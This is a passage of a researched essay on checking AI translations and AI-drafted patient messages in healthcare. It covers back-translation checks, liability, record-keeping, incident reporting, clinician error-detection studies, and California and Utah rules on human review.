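The proposal has an advantage over grading translations at a desk. An accurate translation can still use words the patient doesn't know, and such a translation would fail this test. The test also compares AI with the human service patients would otherwise get.

An experiment in London shows how the standard could go wrong. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) randomly gave healthy Bengali and Sylheti speakers either a Google Translate version or a professional translation of a booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer. The machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning, and the professional one had 1. In one place, a sentence about a medicine killing myeloma cells became an instruction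 to the patient to kill them. Yet similar shares of the two groups understood that the treatment aims to prolong life but can't cure the disease (16.4% with the machine translation and 15.0% with the professional one).

The two versions look equal on comprehension alone, mainly because almost nobody understood either. A useful test therefore needs a minimum level of comprehension as well as a comparison. Its questions also have to cover the sentences where an error would be dangerous, because a question about the purpose of treatment won't detect a wrong dose on the next page.

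The London study was also too small to show that the two versions were equally good. With about 60 people in each group, the machine version could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points worse to 14 points better. If 80% of patients understand the professional translation and a hospital will accept a loss of at most 5 points, then by the usual formula a trial needs about 1,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good versions meet this limit. A trial that large is possible in Spanish but hardly possible in Somali, where the need for evidence is greater.

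In the second part of the London study, participants had a simulated consent visit with a doctor and an interpreter. Of those given a professionally translated form with the Bengali printed alongside the English, 60% understood the aim of treatment, compared with 35% of those given an English-only form. This layout would also make checking easier, because an interpreter can compare each line with the English next to it.

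### Combining the checks

The sequence below is for a clinician with no translator available. It combines findings from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Rewrite the English before translating it. Use short sentences, spell out abbreviations and replace jargon. "Take clonazepam for one week while your other medicines start to work" is much safer than "clonazepam bridge".
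2. Have a different company's model translate the result back, in a new session that doesn't contain the English.
3. Write down the questions that matter, such as which drug, how much, how often, for how long and when to come back. Answer them from the back-translation and compare the answers with the original.
4. Ask an AI judge to compare the two texts, or get a quality score. Stop the message if either finds a serious problem, but don't let a good score override a mismatch from the previous step.
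5. Use teach-back through a qualified interpreter, or have the patient demonstrate the dose.

If the back-translation looks wrong, the doctor will naturally reword the sentence and try again. Retrying once is sensible, but retrying many times is risky. Suppose the software gets a difficult sentence wrong 80% of the time, and the back-translation hides one error in ten. In 100 attempts, 20 correct translations and 8 wrong ones would look fine, so 29% of the translations that pass would be wrong. A sentence that keeps failing should go to a translator.

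The doctor needs a bilingual person when the checks disagree and rewording doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the doctor can't tell which pass was wrong. A bilingual person is also needed when an undetected error could cause serious, irreversible harm, as with consent to surgery or the dose of a blood thinner. The aids can reduce the risk in such messages, but not to an acceptable level.

The reliability of these checks also depends on the language. Martos and colleagues found AI translation worse than professional work for Somali. In a language like this, the AI translator, the back-translator and the AI judge were all trained on the same limited supply of text, so the checks are likely to be weakest in the languages where AI translates worst. A good result is therefore a poor reason to skip calling an interpreter unless the hospital has tested the whole sequence in the patient's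 language.

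## Recording the check and answering for errors

Some errors will get past every check described so far. When one does, staff have to find out what the patient received, who approved it and who else has the same text. They can do that quickly only if someone made a record at the time. They also have to settle who answers for the error.

### Who answers for what

Broadly, the clinician is responsible for the content of a message, the interpreter or translator for rendering it faithfully, and the hospital for providing someone qualified to do so. Maya's antibiotic dose, 2.5 mL twice a day, illustrates this division.

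| What went wrong | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|
| The pediatrician typed 25 mL in the English | The pediatrician |
| A qualified translator turned 2.5 mL into 25 mL | The translator and the company that employs them |
| A receptionist with untested Spanish wrote the translation | The hospital |
| Software wrote 25 mL and nobody reviewed it | The hospital |
| Software wrote 25 mL and a qualified translator approved it | The translator for missing it, and the hospital for its choice of software and the time it allowed |

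These divisions aren't strict, and a lawyer for the family would probably sue several of these people and organizations at once.

*Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (Van Kempen, 2007) lists four legal risks for a doctor who can't communicate with a patient: giving the wrong care, treating without informed consent, failing to warn about a drug's risks, and breaching the patient's privacy, for instance by using a relative as interpreter. An accurate explanation doesn't protect the doctor if the patient can't understand the language. Doctors in Kansas judged Rita Quintero, a Tarahumara woman from Mexico, to be mentally ill, and she spent 12 years in a hospital. The doctors argued that they had offered her the relevant information in English or Spanish. She had little command of either, and a federal appeals court let her suit go ahead.

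The federal regulation places its duties on the organization that provides the care. A hospital that hires an outside interpreting company must still ensure that the interpreters are qualified, as Youdelman and de Kervor explain. If it doesn't, HHS can investigate, and patients can sometimes sue. For example, HHS's *Language Assistance Services Expanded at Mee Memorial Hospital* (2014) announced an agreement in which the hospital itself promised to improve access.

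Interpreters and translators answer for fidelity under their professional codes and contracts. NCIHC's *Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting* (2024) states that human interpreters and the companies that employ them are responsible for the quality of their interpreting. It tells hospitals to ask AI vendors who is liable when the software is wrong.

The regulation's review clause applies to the provider that uses machine translation, so a hospital can't avoid it by blaming the vendor. A contract can require the vendor to reimburse the hospital for damages, but it can't cancel the hospital's duties to patients. The vendor may also have federal duties, since Youdelman and de Kervor's list of covered organizations includes contractors to recipients of federal money.

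A hospital also needs information that only the vendor has. Its contract should require the vendor to announce model changes in advance, keep enough data to reconstruct a translation, and report serious errors that other customers find. Those reports matter because software can repeat a mistake at every hospital that uses it, while a human translator's mistake usually affects one document.

### What a usable record contains

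The regulation, as published in the eCFR, requires little documentation. When a patient asks for an accompanying adult to interpret, the hospital must document the request and the adult's agreement. The machine translation clause requires a review but no record of it. A hospital that keeps no record may find it hard to prove later that the review took place.

*Managing Patients with Limited English Proficiency* (2011), an article from Pennsylvania's patient safety agency, recommends a fuller note when patients bring their own interpreter. Staff should record that the patient declined free help, the interpreter's name and relationship to the patient, and which parts of the visit they interpreted. A doctor who later doubts the patient's history can then see who interpreted it.

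A record for an AI translation can follow the same principle. In this invented example, a translator has corrected the Spanish version of Maya's instructions. The page also contains a standard paragraph on storing antibiotics, which another translator reviewed earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Discharge instructions for Maya, English version 2, approved by Dr. Brandt on March 2 at 2:10 p.m. |
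| Standard text | Antibiotic storage paragraph, Spanish version 3, reviewed by J. Soler on January 28 |
| Target language | Spanish |
| System | Hospital translation tool 5.2, model version of February 14 |
| Reviewer | R. Medina, staff translator, certified from English into Spanish |
| Extent of check | Compared every sentence written for Maya with the English; did not recheck the standard paragraph |
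| Changes | "cada dos días" to "dos veces al día"; "la medicamento" to "el medicamento"; added "que dure más de dos días" after "fiebre" |
| Release | March 2 at 3:05 p.m., on paper, to Maya's mother |
| Later correction | March 4 at 9:40 a.m.: the storage paragraph told parents to throw away leftover medicine after 4 days instead of 14; interpreter and Dr. Brandt phoned the mother; new page sent |

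The record needs a version number for the source text because a clinician may edit the English after the translator has finished, and a correct translation of version 1 can be wrong for version 2. It also needs the model's version because a vendor can replace the model without renaming the product. Keeping the machine's draft as well as the final text lets the hospital see whether software or a person introduced an error.

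The most important field here is the extent of the check, though it is easy to leave out. Medina followed the hospital's procedure and never looked at the storage paragraph. Without that field, anyone investigating the error would assume she had read "4 days" and approved it.

### A signed statement and a ticked box

A translator who signs a statement of accuracy typically identifies the document and the two languages, declares competence in both, and states that the translation is complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge. A ticked box marked "reviewed" includes none of this, and it doesn't show whether the reviewer compared every sentence with the English or only read the Spanish for grammar.

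The Bronx pharmacists who checked Spanish labels without being fluent in Spanish had looked at the labels, so they could honestly have ticked "reviewed", but not signed a statement that they read Spanish and had compared the two versions.

A signature proves very little if the signer didn't understand what they were signing. *Managing Patients with Limited English Proficiency* quotes a report about a patient who received four capsules of a stool softener, with English instructions to take one in the morning and another in the evening as needed. English was the patient's second language, and the hospital had no Spanish form. The patient signed a record acknowledging that they understood the form, then took all four capsules within 12 hours. No harm resulted.

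A translator's signed statement makes clear what the translator claims to have done, so that others can test the claim. It does not guarantee accuracy, as the professional translations in the Seattle study show.

### After someone finds an error

Suppose a Spanish-speaking nurse notices on March 4 that the message says "4 days". The first job is to withdraw the storage paragraph so that no more families receive it while staff investigate.

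Someone then has to phone Maya's mother, who might otherwise throw the antibiotic away on day 4 of a 10-day course. Dr. Brandt should be on the call with a qualified interpreter, because the mother may ask a medical question. They tell her plainly that the page was wrong, as an interpreter does when she makes a mistake during a visit. They also ask how she has been giving the medicine, since she may already have acted on the error.

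The mother needs a new page that clearly replaces the old one. The hospital should correct its own copy but keep the faulty version, marked as withdrawn. If Maya gets worse, her doctors will need to know what her mother read.

Staff must then find the other families. Suppose the hospital has put version 3 of the paragraph into 180 Spanish instructions, and 40 of those children are still taking antibiotics. Staff call those 40 families first. The other 140 children should have finished, but some may have stopped after four days, so a pediatrician has to decide which of them need a follow-up. If the hospital had not recorded which version each instruction used, staff would have to open every Spanish instruction it has sent.

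How widely staff should search for related errors depends on where the error began. If the English paragraph is right, only the Spanish version needs fixing. If the English contains "4 days", every translation is affected. If the software mistranslated a phrase, staff should look for other documents in which the same model translated that phrase.

Finally, someone reports the incident. AHRQ defines a "near miss" as an event that could have injured a patient but didn't, because of luck or because someone intervened in time. The "every two days" error that Medina corrected fits that definition. Filing a report for each such correction would take time translators need for reviewing, but a hospital can count the serious ones from its review records.

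### What incident systems miss

*The Impact of Language Barriers on Patient Safety in Pennsylvania* (Sanchez, 2025) found 336 reports involving a language barrier in the state's incident system for 2024. Of these, 277 described a problem with interpreting, most often that no certified interpreter was available. Only 22 concerned translated materials. In seven of those, the materials didn't exist, and in seven others the translation was wrong or incomplete.

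Seven reports in a year can't be close to the true number of faulty translations in a state where more than 500,000 people have limited English. At the error rate assumed in the earlier example, a single hospital that didn't review its translations would produce about 200 seriously faulty documents a year. Even a tenth of that would be 20, more than the seven reported.

The most likely reason is that staff can report only what they notice. Everyone in the room notices when an interpreter is missing, but a nurse who reads only English can't tell that a Spanish sentence is wrong. The pattern is similar in Sweden, where incident reports in one region between 2012 and early 2016 mainly concerned interpreters who were absent at the agreed time, according to *Register-based study concerning the problematic situation of using interpreting service*.

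Reports that do get filed often lack the details needed to learn from them. *Managing Patients with Limited English Proficiency* analyzed 232 Pennsylvania reports from 2004 to 2010. Only 55% named the patient's language, and 34% mentioned an interpreter. AHRQ describes a survey of 60 American hospitals, begun in 2005, in which only one hospital broke down its adverse events by language, and it found clusters among patients who spoke English as a second language. AHRQ also found that hospitals tended to file the language errors they recorded under "communication errors", so nobody could separate them from other errors, such as a misheard phone call between two English speakers.

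Medical charts have the same gap. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* cites an Australian study of 78 emergency visits by patients with limited English, in which the charts documented an interpreter for one visit. Interpreters may have attended others, but the charts don't show whether they did.

*Cancer care disparities among patients with limited English proficiency* recommends training all staff, including interpreters, to report safety events and near misses. This would help because interpreters notice errors that clinicians can't, but a telephone interpreter from an outside company may not have access to the hospital's reporting system. Incident forms also need separate entries for "no interpreter" and "wrong translation", and a field for the AI system. Even then, reports are a poor way to estimate an error rate, and it is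 better to plant errors and reread a sample of released documents.

### Willie Ramirez

The best-known American case began in Florida on January 22, 1980, when 18-year-old Willie Ramirez developed a severe headache and fell into a coma. His Cuban family thought a fast-food hamburger had made him ill. In Cuban Spanish, *intoxicado* describes a person who is sick from something they ate or drank. The emergency doctor thought Ramirez was intoxicated and treated him for a drug overdose.

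The misdiagnosis had other causes besides the mistranslated word that people often focus on. Clancy (2012), in *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills*, writes that the doctor also relied on a physical examination. Nobody asked for an interpreter, because Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend was giving the doctor some information in English. The family knew Ramirez didn't use drugs but were reluctant to contradict a doctor. According to Price-Wise, in *An Intoxicating Error*, the girlfriend had also mentioned an argument between the couple. This would have made a deliberate overdose seem more likely.

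Ramirez's mother recalled using an English form of the word herself. Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which relies on Price-Wise's research, quotes the mother as saying she told the doctor that the hamburger "intoxicated" her son and that there had been no alcohol or drugs. If she remembered correctly, the doctor heard an ordinary English word that seemed to need no interpreting, but her denial should have made him question what she meant by it.

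Van Kempen writes that nobody in the emergency department spoke Spanish, but Working Immigrants reports that one of the physicians present came from Bolivia, where the Cuban meaning is unknown. The second account is probably more reliable, because Price-Wise interviewed the family. It also suggests that fluency in Spanish may not be enough when the checker and the patient come from different countries.

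Ramirez went to intensive care with a diagnosis of "probable intentional drug overdose". Doctors did not order a neurological consultation for more than two days while he bled inside his skull, and he was left quadriplegic. The intensive care doctors might have had reason to question the diagnosis if someone had recorded that the history came from a teenager and a mother with limited English, without an interpreter.

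Ramirez sued the hospital, the paramedics, and the emergency and attending physicians. Van Kempen and Working Immigrants put the settlement at about $71 million. Decola's *Making Language Access to Health Care Meaningful* cites a 1983 newspaper headline that called it a "Million-Dollar Settlement". The figures may be compatible if the larger one is the total of payments over a lifetime of care, which Working Immigrants says the money was for.

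### Malpractice claims

The main count of such disputes comes from Quan and Lynch, who in 2010 reviewed the claims of a malpractice insurer operating in four states. They examined 1,373 claims, according to Gonzales, in *Medical interpreters in short supply as health coverage grows*, and identified 35 (2.5%) in which a language barrier may have contributed to harm. AHRQ summarizes the results:

- The insurer paid $2,289,000 in damages and settlements, and $2,793,800 in legal fees.
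- In 32 of the 35 cases, providers didn't use competent interpreters. Relatives or friends interpreted in 12, including children in two.
- Twelve cases involved a failure to translate documents such as consent forms and discharge instructions.
- In nearly all the cases, staff had poorly documented the patient's limited English or need for an interpreter.

The 2.5% is a share of one insurer's claims, so it doesn't measure how often language barriers injure patients. Van Kempen points out that patients who struggle with the health system because of language often struggle with the legal system too, so they are unlikely to sue. The reviewers probably missed other cases because of poor documentation. The National Health Law Program, which campaigns for language access, commissioned the study, although that doesn't make the counts wrong.

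The larger limitation for this topic is that almost all the cases involved missing or unqualified help. They are good evidence that going without an interpreter is risky, but include very little about errors that a qualified checker missed.

More recent figures are less specific. MPL Association's *Financial Impact of Medical Miscommunication* reports that communication failures contributed to 40% of malpractice cases in a recent analysis, up from 31% a decade earlier, but those figures cover communication failures of every kind. *The Role of Language Barriers in Medical Liability Claims* reports that MLMIC, a New York insurer, pays out more often when a claim involves a language barrier. The harm may be worse in those cases, or they may be harder to defend.

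Missing records can make malpractice claims harder to defend against. In a case in *ED Malpractice Claims Allege Failure to Obtain Translator*, relatives testified that the patient said he had asked for an interpreter and hadn't got one. The doctor testified to having talked with the patient without difficulty. A note of the patient's preferred language and his answer to an offer of an interpreter could have settled the point. The Durango Herald reports that in a suit over the death of Larry Williams, his family's lawyers asked the court to hold a hospital liable for failing to provide a Navajo interpreter. The hospital's lawyers deny wrongdoing by its medical staff, according to The Journal's *Larry Williams wasn't given a Navajo translator*.

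### Disputes over AI translation

There seems to be no public complaint, settlement or ruling from 2025 or 2026 about an AI translation that a hospital gave a patient. Recent federal agreements on communication concern other problems. Bayhealth Medical Center resolved a deaf person's complaint with HHS (2026) in February, and a Pennsylvania hospital reached an agreement with HHS (2026) in September over the emergency care of a deaf patient.

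The absence of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who follows a fluent but wrong instruction may never learn that it was wrong, and malpractice claims can take years.

The closest rulings involve police officers who used Google Translate to ask for consent to a search. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by a critic of AI interpreting, describes two American cases. In Kansas, Google Translate translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which can mean "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the officer found about 14 pounds of drugs. In 2018 a federal court excluded the evidence because the consent wasn't clear enough. A Pennsylvania appeals court reached a similar result in 2021, in a case where the trooper hadn't used the professionally translated consent forms in his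 vehicle.

In both cases, the party that chose the software bore the consequences of its errors. A court might reason similarly about consent to surgery, although medical consent follows different legal rules. The Kansas court could also examine the exact wording, because a record of the Spanish survived and professional interpreters could assess it. If a hospital kept no copy of its software's messages to a patient, a court would have to rely on two people's memories.

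Keeping recordings creates a different legal risk. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital over software that records and transcribes visits. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital let the vendor take recordings elsewhere and use them to improve its products. A hospital that records AI interpreting to trace errors therefore has to decide who may use the recordings and when to delete them.

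### Whether a signature shifts the blame

If every AI translation needs a human signature, the reviewer may take the blame for other people's decisions. Suppose a hospital gives Medina 100 short texts to review in six hours. That leaves 3.6 minutes for each, about half the average time the linguists in Brewster's study took. If she misses a wrong dose in the ninetieth text, the record will include her name but not that of the manager who set the quota.

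The legal cases offer only limited reassurance. Ramirez sued the hospital and the people who treated him, and Quintero sued her doctors and the state. But neither case involved a qualified reviewer whom the defendants could have blamed. Lawsuits also don't show what happens inside a hospital, where a translator can lose her job or contract without a court being involved.

The reply is that people check more carefully when their name is on the result. This is plausible, because when several people handle a document and nobody signs it, each can assume that someone else read it properly. A signature also discourages unqualified people from approving text they can't read. But it can't give Medina more time, and reviewers who expect punishment have a reason to stay silent when they later discover their own mistakes. The Swedish study cites earlier research in which health care staff thought a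 workplace culture of reporting without guilt improved safety.

A hospital could test the reply with the planted errors it uses to measure reviewers. It could require a signed statement for half of the documents and a ticked box for the rest, and within each group allow seven minutes for some documents and three and a half for others. Suppose reviewers with seven minutes catch 80% of errors when they sign and 70% when they tick a box, but reviewers with half as long catch about 50% either way. Signing would then help only when reviewers have enough time. These figures are invented, and the real result could differ.

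Until someone runs such a test, it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only for what she had the time and authority to change. Medina needs the power to correct the text, question the clinician, and stop a document from going out. She should also be able to limit her statement to the parts she checked, as she did with the storage paragraph. If a manager releases a document despite her objection, the record should show that the manager approved it.

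## Applying these practices to other messages written by AI

Medina could correct Maya's instructions because she had the pediatrician's English to compare with the Spanish. AI also writes messages in the reader's own language, and a patient can understand every word of one without knowing whether it is right. Somebody with medical or legal knowledge therefore has to check it.

The best checking in medical interpreting and translation has six elements: a source to compare the message with, a checker who has passed a test, the power to stop a message, open correction of errors, limits on what anyone attempts, and a record. Some of these carry over to other AI-written messages more easily than others.

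### Three kinds of message

Many hospitals have a patient portal, a website where patients read their records and write to clinicians. Suppose Mr. Ellis writes that his knee hurts and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The hospital's software drafts a reply: "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a few days. Take it with food." That is reasonable advice for most people, but Mr. Ellis takes a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. His doctor has to remember his medicines or look them up to catch the error, because comparing the reply with his question won't reveal it.

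A simplified discharge summary is much closer to a translation. Hospital doctors write these summaries largely for other doctors, and AI rewrites them in plain language, so the checker has an original to compare the new version with. However, the AI often explains things the original doesn't mention. *What's Going On With Me* examined 860 sentences that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote for patients from discharge letters. About 72% came from the letters, and GPT-4 added 24% from its own medical knowledge. A checker can't tell whether an added sentence is true by comparing it with the letter.

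Thirty-one of the 860 sentences (3.6%) were medically wrong. If errors were independent, about half of all 20-sentence letters would contain at least one. Letters about high blood pressure took 83% of their sentences from the original and had errors in 2.5%, while letters about diabetic kidney disease took 63% and had errors in 4.5%. This fits the idea that added sentences are more likely to be wrong, but the difference could also be due to chance or to kidney disease being harder to explain.

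An insurer's letter refusing to pay for a treatment is a good test of these practices outside clinical care, because the reader may have to go without the treatment or pay a lot of money for it. Insurers increasingly use AI to review claims, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). If an employee made the decision and AI only wrote the letter, a checker can compare the letter with the decision. If AI also made the decision, the letter may match it and still be wrong, so the checker has to check the decision against the patient's file and the terms of the insurance plan.

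| Element | Portal reply | Simplified discharge summary | Insurer's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Partial: the question, the patient's record and medical guidance | The original, except for added sentences | The decision, the patient's file and the plan's terms |
| Tested checker | Has a medical license, but no test in checking drafts | The same | Has to know both medicine and the plan |
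| Power to stop it | Yes, if nothing goes out until a clinician sends it | Yes, if the ward waits for the check | Only if the employee can reopen the decision |
| Open correction | A second message through the portal | A phone call and a new page | A new letter and more time to appeal |
| Limits on scope | No AI drafts about urgent symptoms | No new advice about treatment | No refusal that a person hasn't decided |
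| Record | Draft, final reply and what the doctor consulted | Both versions, with additions marked | Decision, reasons and the person who approved it |

Open correction, limits on scope and records carry over to all three with little change, because they depend on how an organization works rather than on language. The power to stop a message carries over if the organization grants it. For example, an insurance employee who can fix the grammar in a refusal letter but can't question the refusal isn't really checking the letter.

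In medical translation, a checker who has passed a test compares the translation with its source text. Other AI-written messages have only a partial equivalent of that source, and hardly any of the people who check them have had to pass such a test. A medical license shows that a doctor knows medicine, but not that she will notice one wrong sentence in a fluent draft. Researchers have tested that skill in clinicians, though those experiments can't show how well insurance employees would do.

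### How many errors clinicians catch

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

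Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At most 45% of doctors sent any given faulty draft unchanged, so at least a fifth of the time a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital would therefore be wrong to treat an edit as proof of a careful check.

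The simulation was small, and nobody's health depended on it. More than one in five of the drafts were faulty. Errors are probably rarer in real use, which may make them harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

Having the source to compare with may help people find omissions, but they can still miss many of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects results from other studies. In one, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and found 62% on average, with individuals ranging from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to notice than other omissions because they often leave a sentence that doesn't make sense.

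Wrong suggestions can also change an expert's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

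The best result for human review comes from dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90%. Doctors who checked portal replies did far worse. One likely reason is that people who check a dictated note have a recording or remember what the doctor said, while doctors who check an AI reply have no earlier version of the answer to compare it with unless they form one themselves.

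Clinicians seem more skeptical of AI drafts at work than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots they used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use before sending them. This should reduce the number of errors that reach patients, but it also means the software saves less time than its buyers may expect.

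### California's notice and Utah's definition of review

California regulates AI-written clinical messages mainly through disclosure. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

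A message doesn't need the notice or the instructions if it was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The legislature added this exemption by amendment before the bill passed (Medical Board of California, 2024). The law doesn't define "read and reviewed", set a minimum review time, or require the provider to open the patient's record.

If Mr. Ellis's doctor reads the ibuprofen reply and approves it without checking his medicines, Mr. Ellis gets bad advice and no sign that AI wrote it. The faulty drafts in the simulation could have qualified for the exemption too, because doctors had read them. The law therefore lets a provider remove the warning even when the reviewer has missed an error.

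The exemption is defensible. A doctor who approves a reply takes responsibility for it, just as she would if an assistant had drafted it, and patients would probably stop reading the notice if every message carried it. The contact instructions are more useful than the label, and a hospital could include them in every message, whoever wrote it. The hospital could also say what the doctor checked, as long as it was true, for example "Dr. Lee compared this advice with your medicine list".

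The section still seems to be in force and unamended. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described it as existing law in August. A newer California law, AB 1979, received its chapter number on September 30, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, the law's title lists changes only to other parts of the state's codes.

AB 1979 could still matter for unreviewed messages. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Providers will have to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's independent judgment when AI output informs care, and they won't be allowed to use AI alone to perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version of the bill, explains that AI may still send reminders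 and other messages that involve no professional judgment. Telling Mr. Ellis that ibuprofen is safe for him arguably involves such judgment. If regulators agree, a provider won't be able to send that advice unreviewed, even with the notice that AB 3030 requires.

Another California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI from presenting itself as a licensed medical professional, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislatures introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July.

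Utah has drafted the most detailed definition of review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which a state office published on November 24 for the 2027 legislative session. A review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider judges that particular output for that particular patient before anyone releases it, and has the power to change or reject it. Five practices don't count:

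- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking after the patient has received the output
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information

The last item would address a translator's complaint about being blamed for errors she had no time to find. The draft isn't law and may change.

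| | California's AB 3030 | Federal machine translation clause | Utah's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Any licensed or certified provider | A qualified human translator | A licensed provider |
| Defines an adequate review | No | No | Yes |
| Without review | The message needs a notice and contact instructions | The provider breaks the rule if the text is critical, except perhaps in an emergency | The system needs a special agreement with the state |

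A rule that requires review protects patients who would ignore a notice, but it can also delay or prevent useful messages. A notice takes almost no work to add, but it prevents no errors by itself. The federal approach seems better to me for advice about medicines, provided that "review" means something like Utah's definition. A notice and a phone number may be enough for general health information, such as how to store an inhaler.

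### Checking advice that has no source

A checker can replace the missing source with several partial ones. For Mr. Ellis, these are his medicine list, his diagnoses and the standard warnings about ibuprofen. Software can break the draft into claims and show the relevant part of the record beside each. "Ibuprofen is fine" would then appear next to his blood thinner, so the doctor wouldn't have to remember that he takes one.

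The record may be wrong too. If another clinic prescribed the blood thinner and nobody added it to the list, the draft will still pass the check. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinical notes with transcripts of the conversations the notes documented. Clinicians had written the notes as reference examples, yet the AI found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The AI may have been too strict, but a record is clearly a less reliable source than an English page that a doctor has just approved.

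Checking for omissions is harder, since a reply may contain nothing false and still leave out "go to the emergency department". Fox and colleagues, who develop tools for evaluating AI output, tested whether an AI judge can spot a missing fact by giving it pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single error. They measured how often the faulty note got the lower score, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

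Asking the judge to look harder didn't fix this. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. On real notes from commercial products, the second version found 85%, but it also flagged 44% of the notes in which earlier checks had found no problem. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the real notes were less complete than the test notes.

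A doctor can use the same method without software. Before reading the draft, she notes, on paper or in her head, what a safe answer has to include, such as "blood thinner, so no ibuprofen" and "come in if the knee is hot and swollen". She then checks the draft for each item. A careful reviser similarly reads the English before the translation.

Some questions have no useful source for checking an answer. If a patient asks whether a new headache is serious, the record may contain nothing about it. The doctor has to ask questions and make her own judgment, which takes about as long as answering without AI. For these messages, limiting what the AI answers makes more sense than checking its drafts, and the software should route the patient to a person without drafting an answer.

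### When there are more messages than checkers

The first way to reduce excess volume is to stop generating text that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a response to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Staff used the drafts 19.4% of the time.

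Suppose a health system still has 10,000 drafts a day that patients want. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random 2% instead would take just over three hours and give a reasonable estimate of how often the software makes errors. But if 100 of the 10,000 drafts are harmful, the sample will contain about two of them, and about 98 will go out. Sampling is a good way to decide whether to keep using the software, but it does almost nothing to protect the patients whose messages weren't in the sample.

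Having people review only the drafts that software flags protects more patients, if the flagging is reliable. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 cases. A basic AI judge flagged 43 cases and an enhanced one flagged 36. Even if every flag was right, the basic judge missed at least 14 of those 57 and the enhanced one at least 21.

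Imperfect flags can still work better than tired people. The share of harmful drafts that a hospital stops is the share that software flags (f) multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch (c):

f × c

If doctors review every draft and catch a third of the errors, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, they stop 33 of 100 harmful drafts. Suppose instead that software flags 80 of the 100, and doctors review only flagged drafts and catch 60% of the errors in them. They then stop 48. Flagging stops more harmful drafts as long as doctors catch more than about 42% of the errors in the flagged ones. That is plausible, because they have fewer drafts to read, more time for each and a reason to suspect an error. The 80% and 60% are assumptions, and a hospital would have to plant errors in drafts to measure its own rates.

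A sensible arrangement combines these methods by having a person review every draft message that names a medicine, a dose or a worrying symptom, along with everything the software flags. Staff also check a random sample of the rest to find what the flags miss. Under Utah's draft, though, checking a sample wouldn't count as a meaningful review of the messages left unchecked. If those messages amounted to clinical decisions, the hospital would need a special agreement with the state.

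Utah already uses such agreements to test AI under close supervision. One covers a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic helps renew prescriptions. According to Tanner, a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in the pilot's first phase as of November. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinical reassessment.

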